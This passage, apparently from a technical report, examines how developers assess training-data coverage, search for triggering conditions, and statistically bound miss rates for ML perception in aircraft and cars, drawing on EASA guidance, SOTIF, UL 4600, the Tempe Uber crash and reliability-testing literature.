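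The DLR researchers tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network for advising pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs gave 55,296,000 boxes. The team reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the network's previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

Two further rules reduced this number. The first excludes vertical gaps too large to shrink to 100 feet, the study's threshold for a conflict, by the time the aircraft are closest. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute covers at most 533 feet in 10 seconds, so with 10 seconds left the rule excludes any gap above 633 feet. The second excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together the rules left 76,416 boxes.

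The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These filled only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.62%. The simulations had other purposes, but the result shows that a large data set can still have low coverage. The procedure also lists every empty box, so engineers can see what to simulate next.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful because it excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart. A bad advisory could turn one aircraft back towards the other, so excluding these encounters assumes that the network won't make this mistake. Assuming that the intruder flies level also limits the result to the simulated scenarios.

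The paper acknowledges that a filled box shows only that someone has exercised the system there, not that it behaved correctly, and describes the study as a proof of concept with few parameters. Engineers would find it much harder to decide which combinations are impossible for a camera, because equations of motion don't determine, for example, which coats people wear in the rain.

### Checking the proportions

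A data set can include every condition in the operating domain and still have them in the wrong proportions. For simple parameters such as time of day or image brightness, EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the data with an expected distribution. It also advises applicants to set requirements for a test before choosing one, so that they don't pick whichever test the data happen to pass.

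The chi-squared test, a common choice, takes the difference between the observed and expected count in each band, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Suppose 20% of encounters should occur at dusk, and the developer has 202 dusk encounters out of 1,000. The statistic is 0.025, and the data pass easily. With 202,000 out of a million, the proportion is the same, but the statistic is 25 and the data fail decisively. This happens because the test checks for any difference from the expected proportions, however small, and a large enough data set nearly always shows one.

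DLR ran into this problem with its simulated flights. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) applied the test to the time left before closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as intended. The data still failed, however many bands the team used. One reason was the size of the data set. Another was that the rows came from successive moments of the same flights, so they were not the independent samples the test assumes.

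The team switched to two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of data points. In the dusk example it is 0.005 for both data sets, well under the 0.1 that the team rates as excellent. The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the expected share of the data in band x and Q(x) is the observed share. The divergence becomes large when a band has almost no data but the developer expected a lot.

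The two measures can give conflicting results. The simulated data covered 93% of the range of altitude differences and reached about 90% of the bands, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution was much broader. The divergence was 1.04, a clear failure on the scale used by Stefani and colleagues, but Cramér's V was 0.17, which they rate as good. Empty bands inflate the divergence, so the team proposes that every band must contain data before anyone relies on either measure. The team's pass marks are guide values, which EASA has not endorsed.

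The expected distribution may itself be wrong. The team assumed a broad bell curve for altitude differences but notes that realistic encounters concentrate near small differences, so some of the failure may come from the assumption rather than the data. The developer of the pedestrian detector faces the same difficulty because nobody publishes the share of pedestrian encounters that involve low sun and a dark coat. The developer could estimate some of these shares from cars already on the road.

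Matching the real proportions is not always desirable either. In MLEAP's air traffic recordings, women spoke about half of the controllers' samples. The project judged this unrepresentative because it took the worldwide share of women among controllers to be 20%. But the additional recordings of women could help the system recognize women's speech as accurately as men's, and a developer might reasonably value that more than matching the real proportions.

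### Methods for whole images, and what MLEAP found

EASA accepts that tests on simple parameters may be too shallow for images, since "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds". It therefore lists methods that work on the images themselves.

One method for checking coverage, principal component analysis (PCA), treats each picture as a long list of pixel values and finds the directions in which the pictures differ most. Engineers then plot every picture as a point along the two or three strongest directions. Tight clusters suggest too many similar pictures, and empty areas suggest missing ones.

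The MLEAP project tried this on its photographs of aircraft damage. The photographs of dents formed a fairly even cloud, but those of lightning strikes formed one tight cluster and a sparse scatter of points. The project could not tell from the plot whether lightning strikes really varied that much or the photographs were a poor sample. When it added altered copies of the photographs, the lightning strike points filled their area much more evenly. The cloud of dents changed shape, which may mean that the dent photographs had become less representative.

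Even the apparent improvement for lightning strikes is weak evidence of completeness. The original collection had 37 photographs across all three data sets, and every added point was a variation on one of them, so the plot could look full without showing any new lightning strikes.

Another method, from earlier work by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, uses a discriminator. This is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the data come from the intended distribution. The probability must be high for data that come from that distribution and low for data that don't. Both requirements are necessary because a function could meet the first alone by always returning a high probability, or the second alone by always returning a low one. Checking a discriminator takes little effort because it doesn't need labelled pictures.

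The developer has to choose the examples that the discriminator should reject. A discriminator that rejects pictures of motorways or snowfields may still fail to detect that a data set of town driving lacks images with low sun. The developer must also already have a trustworthy sample of the intended distribution. Similar detectors can check individual inputs while the car is driving, but this raises further problems.

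MLEAP tested many other methods on its three use cases: air traffic speech, aircraft damage and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Few worked on all three. For instance, PCA gave poor results on speech, and a method that examines how a network separates its classes was inconclusive on the damage photographs. Most of the tools measured general data quality and gave only indirect information about completeness or representativeness.

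The MLEAP consortium concluded that assessors must work case by case and that most cases require extensive expert work. It recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after, and asks developers to document which methods they chose and why. The advice is sensible but gives an assessor little basis for rejecting a data set. Two experts could examine the same images with different tools and reach different conclusions, and MLEAP offers no threshold for deciding between them.

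### What a list of parameters leaves out

The main objection to counting boxes or pairs is that the counts cover only the listed parameters. The detector might fail because a pedestrian's coat matches a hedge, or because a shop window reflects a second street. If neither condition is a parameter, the developer can reach 100% coverage without a single example of either. Adding parameters helps with problems engineers have thought of, but each new parameter with five bands multiplies the number of boxes by five.

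One response is to take the parameters from the network itself. Its inner layers turn each picture into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and engineers can look for regions of this feature space where the data are sparse. The features can reflect textures and shapes that no one listed as parameters.

But features come from the same training that the developer wants to check. If glare hides a pedestrian from the network, the picture may have nearly the same features as one of an empty road. It would then fall in one of the best-covered regions, and the check would find no gap. Stefani and colleagues likewise note in their study of complete boxes that inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a network, and they regard coverage of parameters and coverage of features as complementary.

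Developers can also use synthetic data. In a simulator, they can place a wheelchair user in front of a low sun on a wet road and vary one condition at a time. The labels are exact because the person's position is set in the simulation, and collecting the data endangers no one. EASA allows applicants to fill gaps with simulated data or with altered copies of real data, such as rotated or cropped images.

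Altered copies would add no new wheelchairs. Simulated scenes can add new objects, but they contain only what somebody chose to model, so they don't cover conditions that nobody listed. They may also look subtly wrong. If simulated glare differs from the glare in the real camera, the network can learn to handle the simulated glare and still fail on the real glare.

EASA therefore prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data as a supplement where appropriate, such as at the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, but the pedestrian detector is not one of them. The detector's developer could use simulation to find conditions in which the detector may perform poorly, then record enough examples of them on real roads to check whether the simulated results hold.

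None of these replies shows that the data contain everything that matters, but they give the developer several chances to notice an omission. Deliberately searching for the causes of failure gives the developer more chances.

### The final check and what the car standards leave open

Objective DM-08 is the last step of the data work. The applicant confirms that it identified the input space correctly, reassesses the ODD, and checks all three data sets against their requirements. It also confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not specify that level. The applicant can finish this check only after verifying the network on its final hardware, because problems found there may require more work on the data.

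ISO/PAS 8800 describes a similar life cycle for car data. The developer derives requirements for a data set from the safety requirements, then designs, builds, verifies, validates and maintains the data set. The developer also analyses how flaws in the data could cause harm. For the pedestrian detector, this might mean tracing a missed wheelchair user to a labelling instruction that mentions only people on foot. This approach ties the data more directly to hazards than a count of boxes does, but the developer still has to choose the parameters, the measures and the pass marks.

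UL 4600 gives developers more freedom because it prescribes no sequence of work. Its prompts on machine learning data cover topics such as collection, labelling, gaps, biases and the independence of validation data. The developer of the driverless taxi could answer them with EASA's methods, the ISO/PAS 8800 life cycle or something else, as long as the argument is sound.

This freedom makes coverage figures hard to compare. If the developer divides each of its ten parameters into two bands instead of five, the number of pairs falls from 1,125 to 180. The same pictures could then achieve 100% coverage because the developer has merged bands such as "dusk" and "night" into "dark". An assessor therefore needs to see the bands behind a coverage figure and the reasons for choosing them.

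## Finding the conditions that make perception fail

A coverage figure shows which conditions the data include, but not which of them will make the detector miss someone. SOTIF therefore has the developer look for weaknesses in the system and for the situations that would expose them.

### From a weakness to a hazard

In the low-sun example, the functional insufficiency might be that the network needs some contrast between a person and the background. The triggering condition, the sun, removes that contrast, so the network draws no box. The brake controller then does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scenario, such as whether the driver brakes in time.

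The developer can intervene at several points. A camera that copes better with bright light reduces the weakness itself, while a radar can allow the vehicle to still brake when a bounding box is missing.

SOTIF's four scenario areas help the developer keep track of this work:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the developer** | Area 1: an adult crosses a dry road at noon | Area 2: a pedestrian stands in front of the low sun |
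| **Unknown to the developer** | Area 4: someone carries a mattress across the road, and the detector copes | Area 3: someone's coat matches the hedge behind them, and the detector fails |

When a road test reveals the problem with the coat, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 once the developer has changed the system and shown that the change works. Nobody needs to search for Area 4 scenarios, because the system already handles them.

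Area 3 will probably never be empty, as industry experts agreed in discussions for *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a US Department of Transportation study. The scenarios that remain there add to the residual risk, which the developer has to compare with the acceptance criterion.

### Looking for triggers on paper

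Becker and colleagues applied a 2019 version of SOTIF to a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which keeps the car in its lane and changes lanes on motorways, with a driver who must take over when asked. They had to adapt SOTIF because that version officially covered only Levels 1 and 2.

The team first took the known limits of each component, such as the camera's field of view, and worked out which conditions would exceed them. It then went through a list of 210 variables describing the outside world, drawn heavily from the coding manuals for a US database of fatal crashes, and considered which of them could cause each unsafe action the system might take. From the crash variables, the team identified a trigger that a study of the sensors alone might have missed. When lane markings are absent, the system follows the car ahead, which may be swerving.

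The study found 59 potential triggers from system limits and 22 from foreseeable misuse, and proposed 126 countermeasures. Of the 59, 20 concerned the camera, radar, satellite positioning and maps, and 35 concerned the algorithms that interpret the data, such as a tracker that registers a lorry's cab but not its flatbed trailer.

The team did no simulation or testing, so the study does not show how many of these triggers would cause a real system to fail. The team also found no clear guidance on how specific a trigger should be. For example, "lane markings with low contrast" counts as one trigger but includes short markings in roadworks and the change from asphalt to concrete. A general list is easier to complete, but a tester needs the specific versions. The number of triggers is therefore a poor measure of how thorough an analysis was.

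*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simpler system in more detail. Its robot vehicle uses four lidars to measure distance with laser pulses, and it brakes when an object comes too close. The team defined an operating domain with a one-way road, a stationary object, clear weather and dry asphalt. They then added potential triggers from a database one at a time and discussed how each affected sensing, interpretation, decision and braking.

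The published extract from their worksheet contains three triggers:

- **Heavy snow** can shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot sees the object too late. The team suggests adding radar.
- **Heavy fog** can look like an object and cause false braking. The suggested remedies are better detection algorithms and additional sensors.
- **Heavy rain** makes the road slippery, so the robot needs more distance to stop. It should detect the rain and brake earlier.

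The rain example shows how a trigger can cause a collision even when perception works. The robot calculates its minimum safe distance by adding the distance it travels before braking to its braking distance. At 50 km/h, with a one-second response and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is about 33 metres. If the wet road halved the braking, the robot would need about 52 metres, but it would still begin responding at 33.

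All three triggers lie outside the declared domain of clear weather and dry asphalt. They help the developer decide when the robot should stop operating or which capabilities to add, but they don't show what could go wrong on a dry, clear day. Adding one trigger at a time also misses combinations. For example, low sun might be harmless unless the pedestrian is standing directly in front of it.

### Searching with data and simulation

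Engineers often organise such analyses with methods designed for faults. A fault tree starts from a hazard, such as "no braking for a pedestrian", and branches down to its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a component failure and traces its consequences. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, points out that fault trees assume independent basic causes and that FMEA assumes a single failure. Neither assumption fits conditions such as low sun, long shadows and glare from a wet road, which tend to occur together on winter afternoons.

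Both methods also depend on what the experts already know. Adee combines expert knowledge with recorded data in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Statistical tests on the data help find causes that the experts left out. In a case study of a lidar system for detecting vehicles, these tests led Adee to add traffic density as a trigger. However, the method needs labelled data, and Adee lists rare events among its limitations.

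Developers can also create difficult conditions artificially. In an image corruption test, engineers blur a labelled picture of a pedestrian or add haze to it, then check whether the network still detects the pedestrian. They don't need to label the picture again because the pedestrian stays in the same place. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes experiments in which blur, defocus and haze caused significant problems for neural networks.

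Some failures depend on context and would be hard to find this way. Koopman's examples include a network that missed a person standing next to a light pole. His later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones.

A simulator can vary the whole scene, but DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that almost all random tests may cover safe cases. A search algorithm can use near-collisions to find more dangerous combinations of conditions, such as sun height and walking speed. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, has built a tool called BreakPoint to find cases that could lead to collisions, and uses the results in its risk model.

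The developer must not treat the failure rate in such a search as the rate on the road. If the detector failed in half of the simulated low-sun encounters, and low-sun encounters made up 1 in 10,000 real encounters, these would account for an expected 50 misses per million real encounters.

### Evaluating known and unknown scenarios

Once the developer has listed the hazardous scenarios, clause 10 of SOTIF covers how to evaluate them. ISO divides this into verifying sensing, planning algorithms, actuation and the integrated system, then evaluating the residual risk. For low sun, engineers might first test the camera against a bright lamp and run the network on recorded encounters. They could then drive the whole car towards a dummy on a test track at sunset.

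A system can behave correctly for the wrong reason. Becker and colleagues give the example of a system that has low confidence in the lane markings but follows the correct ones by chance. Similarly, the car might brake in front of the dummy only because the network put a false box on a nearby bollard. Testers therefore need to check the network's boxes as well as whether the car brakes.

Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, for which engineers cannot design specific tests. They can instead use long road trials, randomised simulations and experience from cars already in service. The 2019 version had developers choose how long to test and justify their choice, and most of the experts Becker and colleagues interviewed considered this a gap.

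An annex to that version suggested setting a target distance to drive without discovering a new hazardous scenario. A developer that changes the system in response to a discovery may have to restart the count, because the change could introduce new hazards. Becker and colleagues also distinguish between driving to discover hazards and driving to confirm that few remain. If the confirmation drives keep revealing new hazards, the developer stopped searching too early or has a problem elsewhere in its validation.

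### UL 4600's prompts and EASA's test cases

UL 4600's prompts can help teams search for triggers, and work best when concrete. For example, a prompt about unusual clothing could lead a team to test raincoats, which nobody had included in the ODD parameters.

EASA instead specifies types of test case. Under objective LM-13, the applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. For the pedestrian detector, the tests might include:

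- **an edge case**, with the sun at the lowest angle that the ODD allows
- **a corner case**, with the lowest sun and the heaviest permitted rain
- **an out-of-distribution (OOD) case**, such as a person in a carnival costume that looks like nothing in the training data
- **an adversarial case**, in which someone has deliberately altered the picture to make the network fail.

Koopman's 2018 slides reproduce an adversarial example from Szegedy and colleagues, in which barely visible changes to a picture stopped a network from recognising a bus.

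With EASA's categories, testers search systematically around the limits of the ODD, but only along parameters that someone has defined. A prompt list can include a condition that the ODD omits, if the list's writers thought of it. Using both makes sense because they can miss different conditions.

### Rare, outside the domain or unlike the training data

Engineers often call any situation that a system handles badly an "edge case". This obscures differences that matter when the developer chooses a remedy.

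A situation can be rare but still inside the ODD. For example, a car whose ODD includes sunny evenings must cope with low sun. Once the training data include 5,000 low-sun encounters, low sun is no longer new to the network, but it is just as rare on the road.

A situation can also be outside the ODD but closely resemble situations inside it. The detector's domain ends at 60 km/h. At 80 km/h, a pedestrian looks much the same, and the network may draw an accurate box, but the car needs more distance to stop.

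Finally, an input can be common and inside the ODD but still unlike the training data. If the developer recorded all its pictures on dry days, the training data would contain no people in raincoats or under umbrellas, though they would appear in the camera images every time it rained.

| Situation | Rare on the road? | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
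| Low sun, with 5,000 examples in the training data | Yes | No | No | Measure the miss rate separately and add radar if necessary |
| A pedestrian ahead at 80 km/h | No | Yes | No | Switch the function off and tell the driver |
| Raincoats, with training data only from dry days | No | No | Yes | Collect data in the rain and retrain |

A situation can belong to more than one category. An overturned lorry on a flooded motorway would be rare, outside the detector's ODD and unlike its training data.

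Koopman's essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, which is a useful warning against dismissing a failure as a freak event. But Koopman also argues that, unless the equipment is defective, every mistake is by definition an edge case. No evidence could contradict that claim, and it can point to the wrong remedy, since more training images will not help if the sun saturates the camera and the pedestrian does not appear in the image at all.

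EASA's objective EXP-05 also combines two of these categories, because it requires a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. A check on speed and brightness would cover the range, but recognising an input outside the distribution, such as an unfamiliar raincoat, would require a different kind of check.

A perception error can prevent a system from detecting that it has left its ODD. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a hands-off driving function that should work only on suitable roads. If the perception system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel while the car still needs steering. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis put this hazard below grade A, partly because the driver remains responsible, but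 its SOTIF analysis still found a hazard that needed further assessment.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

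The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
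| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane.

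The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in such cases the system was designed to slow the car only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a video. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its poor oversight of operators.

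The system recorded no sensor or system failures, so SOTIF fits the crash better than ISO 26262 does. The perception system had a performance insufficiency, since it could not consistently classify a person pushing a bicycle. The specification was also insufficient, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

The situation was within the system's domain and not especially unusual. Uber permitted testing at night, on urban roads and at up to 45 mph. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for such crossings. The general scenario belonged in Area 2, but Uber had relied on the operator to handle it.

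Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The newer version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping earlier positions would have helped on its own.

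The crash is a reason to test the invented detector on entire encounters, through to the brake command. A test that checked only whether the sensors had detected something at the woman's position would have counted more than five seconds of the encounter as successful.

### The long tail

Uber's engineers knew about pedestrians away from crosswalks, so Uber could have prepared for one. Koopman's long-tail argument is about hazards that are each so rare that testing will reveal few of them, but so numerous that together they matter. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) likewise criticise safety standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards when a driverless car operates in an open world.

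Koopman's 2018 slides compare two imaginary vehicles. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and both complete a billion miles of testing:

- The first vehicle faces 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. Testing reveals each type about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all.
- The second faces 100,000 types, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only about 1% of them. Even if the engineers fix every one, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

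Both vehicles would have about 1,000 surprises during the test, but the number of types that appear exactly once can distinguish them. The first vehicle would probably have no such types, and the second would have about 990.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this number to estimate how often unseen types will occur:

chance that the next encounter involves an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

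This works because an encounter removed at random from the records would have a trigger type not found in the remaining records only if that type had appeared exactly once. The share of encounters whose trigger type appeared once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next encounter will have a new type of trigger.

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector records a million encounters and finds 40 trigger types that each appear once. The estimate is 40 divided by 1 million, so about 40 in every million encounters involve unseen types. If the detector missed the pedestrian in all of them, its miss rate would be 40 times its budget. Fixing the 40 known types would not remove this risk, because the estimate concerns types that have not yet appeared.

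The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The encounters are independent and resemble future driving.** Records from one city in summer would say little about winter elsewhere.
- **Engineers notice the triggers and classify them consistently.** If they divided "low sun" into separate types for each coat colour, they would have more types that appeared once and a higher estimate.
- **Every unseen trigger causes a miss.** This is pessimistic, because the network may handle many new situations correctly. But if even 1 in 40 caused a miss, unseen types would use up the entire budget and leave nothing for known ones.

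A low estimate would not prove the detector is safe either. A trigger that occurs once per million encounters is enough to use up the budget, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million encounters.

The records would also take a long time to collect, since a million encounters would require 10 million hours of driving. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driven 500 hours a year, could drive that much in a year, but probably only after the cars were on sale.

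Nobody knows how heavy the real tail is, and Koopman's slides put a question mark beside the idea that real driving follows such a distribution. The later essay argues more confidently that there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if possible at all.

### How developers respond

One response is to learn more from each failure. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes tools that use generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. This can help with situations similar to those the company has already seen, but it's less clear that it helps with unrelated ones. Retraining can also fail. Koopman's essay cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

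*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers a different argument, in which the developer monitors its fleet closely and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes an accident. This could work if each new trigger usually produces a few harmless incidents first. The argument is weaker when one event affects many cars at once, as when a new style of reflective jacket becomes popular within a few weeks.

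Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, whom a car can contact when it cannot interpret a scene. Koopman considers them essential at present, but points out that the car must recognise when it needs help, and neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistants also make mistakes. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) attributes to a remote assistant a January 2026 incident in which a robotaxi in Austin improperly passed a stopped school bus.

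Remote assistance could not help the pedestrian detector, because an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene and the car has about one second to brake. A second type of sensor, such as radar, is more promising because it can detect a pedestrian the camera missed, even if nobody knows why the camera failed. To reduce 40 misses per million encounters to one, the radar would have to detect 39 of every 40 pedestrians the camera missed. The developer would have to show that the radar can do this for triggers the developer has not yet seen, some of which might affect both sensors.

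## Testing the trained network and counting the evidence

Searching for triggers shows the developer how the detector can fail. To estimate how often it will fail, the developer runs the finished network on encounters it has never processed and counts the misses. How well that count predicts misses in future driving depends on how many encounters the test contained, where they came from and whether anyone used them to improve the network.

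### The generalisation gap and the VC bound

A network usually does better on its training pictures than on new ones, because training fits the weights to those particular pictures. Objective LM-04 in EASA's concept paper requires applicants to put an upper limit on this difference, called the generalisation gap. The training pictures may by chance be unrepresentative, so the limit comes with a probability, δ (delta), that the true gap is larger.

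In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis linked the gap to the flexibility of the family of models that training selects from. Their measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points into any two groups, unless the points lie on one line, but there is no set of four points for which they can do this. Their VC dimension is therefore three.

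EASA prints this version of the bound, where d is the VC dimension and N is the number of training samples:

gap < √( (d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

If d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 0.001, the first term is 1 million × log 20, or about 3 million. The second is about 7, which is negligible. Dividing by 10 million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. If the detector missed 0.8% of pedestrians in the training pictures, the developer could conclude only that it will miss fewer than 56% of them in new ones. Reducing the margin to 0.2 percentage points would take about 4 trillion samples, which would take the car's camera more than 6,000 years to collect.

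One million is also a low estimate of the VC dimension, which for such networks generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. The detector has 30 million weights. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (2011) notes that the exact value is very difficult to find in interesting cases.

The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network in the family. A large family includes networks that memorise the training pictures and fail on everything else, and the formula does not depend on which network the training found. EASA concludes that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It allows for methods that give tighter bounds, such as compressing the network and calculating the bound for the simpler version.

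### A bound from an independent test set

In the meantime, EASA suggests deriving the bound from a large test set. Once the developer has fixed the network, the bound has to hold only for that network, so the VC dimension drops out. For n independent test samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true error can exceed the measured one:

gap < √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

With 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the margin of error is about 0.006. If the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in the test, the developer can claim a true miss rate of at most 1.6%. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network.

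This bound assumes independent samples. If the 100,000 samples are ten nearly identical pictures from each of 10,000 encounters, the developer has little more than 10,000 independent samples, and the margin is closer to 0.019.

The samples must also come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Weighting can correct the proportions of these conditions, but it cannot make up for any that the test set leaves out.

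Finally, the developer must not have used the test set to choose or improve the network. Limited reuse raises the margin only slightly if the developer fixes the candidates in advance. Picking the best of 1,000 finished networks replaces log(1/δ) with log(1,000/δ), which raises the margin from 0.006 to 0.008. Repeated adjustment raises it more. If the developer makes 100 rounds of changes, each depending on whether the last one improved the test score, the process could end in any of 2¹⁰⁰ networks, and the margin rises to about 0.02.

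Auditors outside aviation rely on the same assumptions. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the scheme of the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA. The scheme requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. A common pitfall in its audits was data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process.

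In objective LM-14, EASA asks applicants to verify the anticipated bound with the test set. An applicant who derived the bound from the same set would have no independent data left to check it against, so a second test set would be sensible.

### Three million encounters without a miss

A margin of 0.006 corresponds to 6,000 misses per million encounters, but the detector is allowed only one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare events, so the developer can get a tighter one by calculating the probabilities directly.

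If the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). To rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%. That requires pn to be about 3, because e⁻³ is 0.0498. The result is the rule of three:

encounters needed without a miss ≈ 3 / p

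To support a claim of one miss per million encounters, the developer needs three million encounters without a miss. At 0.1 encounters an hour, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A hundred test cars, each driven 12 hours a day, would take 68 years.

The developer can plan a longer test that tolerates some misses:

| Misses allowed in the test | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Hours of driving |
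|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 63 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 105 million |

A good detector can easily fail the shortest test. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 3 million encounters is three times better than the budget requires, but has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a miss. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times better than required.

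Aviation researchers had reached similar conclusions by 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one copy would have to run without failure for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a one-half chance of surviving another t hours, if nothing else is known about it.

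Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality, a figure that again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

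### Getting by with less driving

One option is to test separately for each condition, such as low sun. Low sun occurs in 1 of 10,000 encounters, so a million encounters include 100 with low sun. If the developer allots these a fifth of the one miss allowed per million encounters, or 0.2 misses, the detector may miss 1 in 500 of them. Showing this takes 1,500 low-sun encounters without a miss, which the developer could stage on a test track. Three million ordinary encounters would include only 300 with low sun.

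This works well for a known, rare trigger, provided the staged encounters resemble real ones and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right. It does not help with the other 99.99% of encounters. The network is now allowed only 0.8 misses per million in those, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3.7 million encounters.

Redundant sensors can miss far fewer pedestrians than a single sensor, but showing this by testing takes many more encounters than testing each sensor separately. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a million. Testing each sensor to the 1-in-1,000 level takes only 3,000 encounters. To support the combined figure, however, the developer has to show that the radar detects 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians *whom the camera misses*. That requires 3,000 camera misses, which take three million encounters to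 collect. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several independently written programs side by side, because testing cannot feasibly establish that their failures are independent at such low rates. Developers can instead argue from physics, for example that sunlight does not blind a radar, but that argument covers only the causes they know about.

Bayesian methods let the developer count evidence from before the road test, such as design reviews. But an optimistic starting assumption can largely determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit them.

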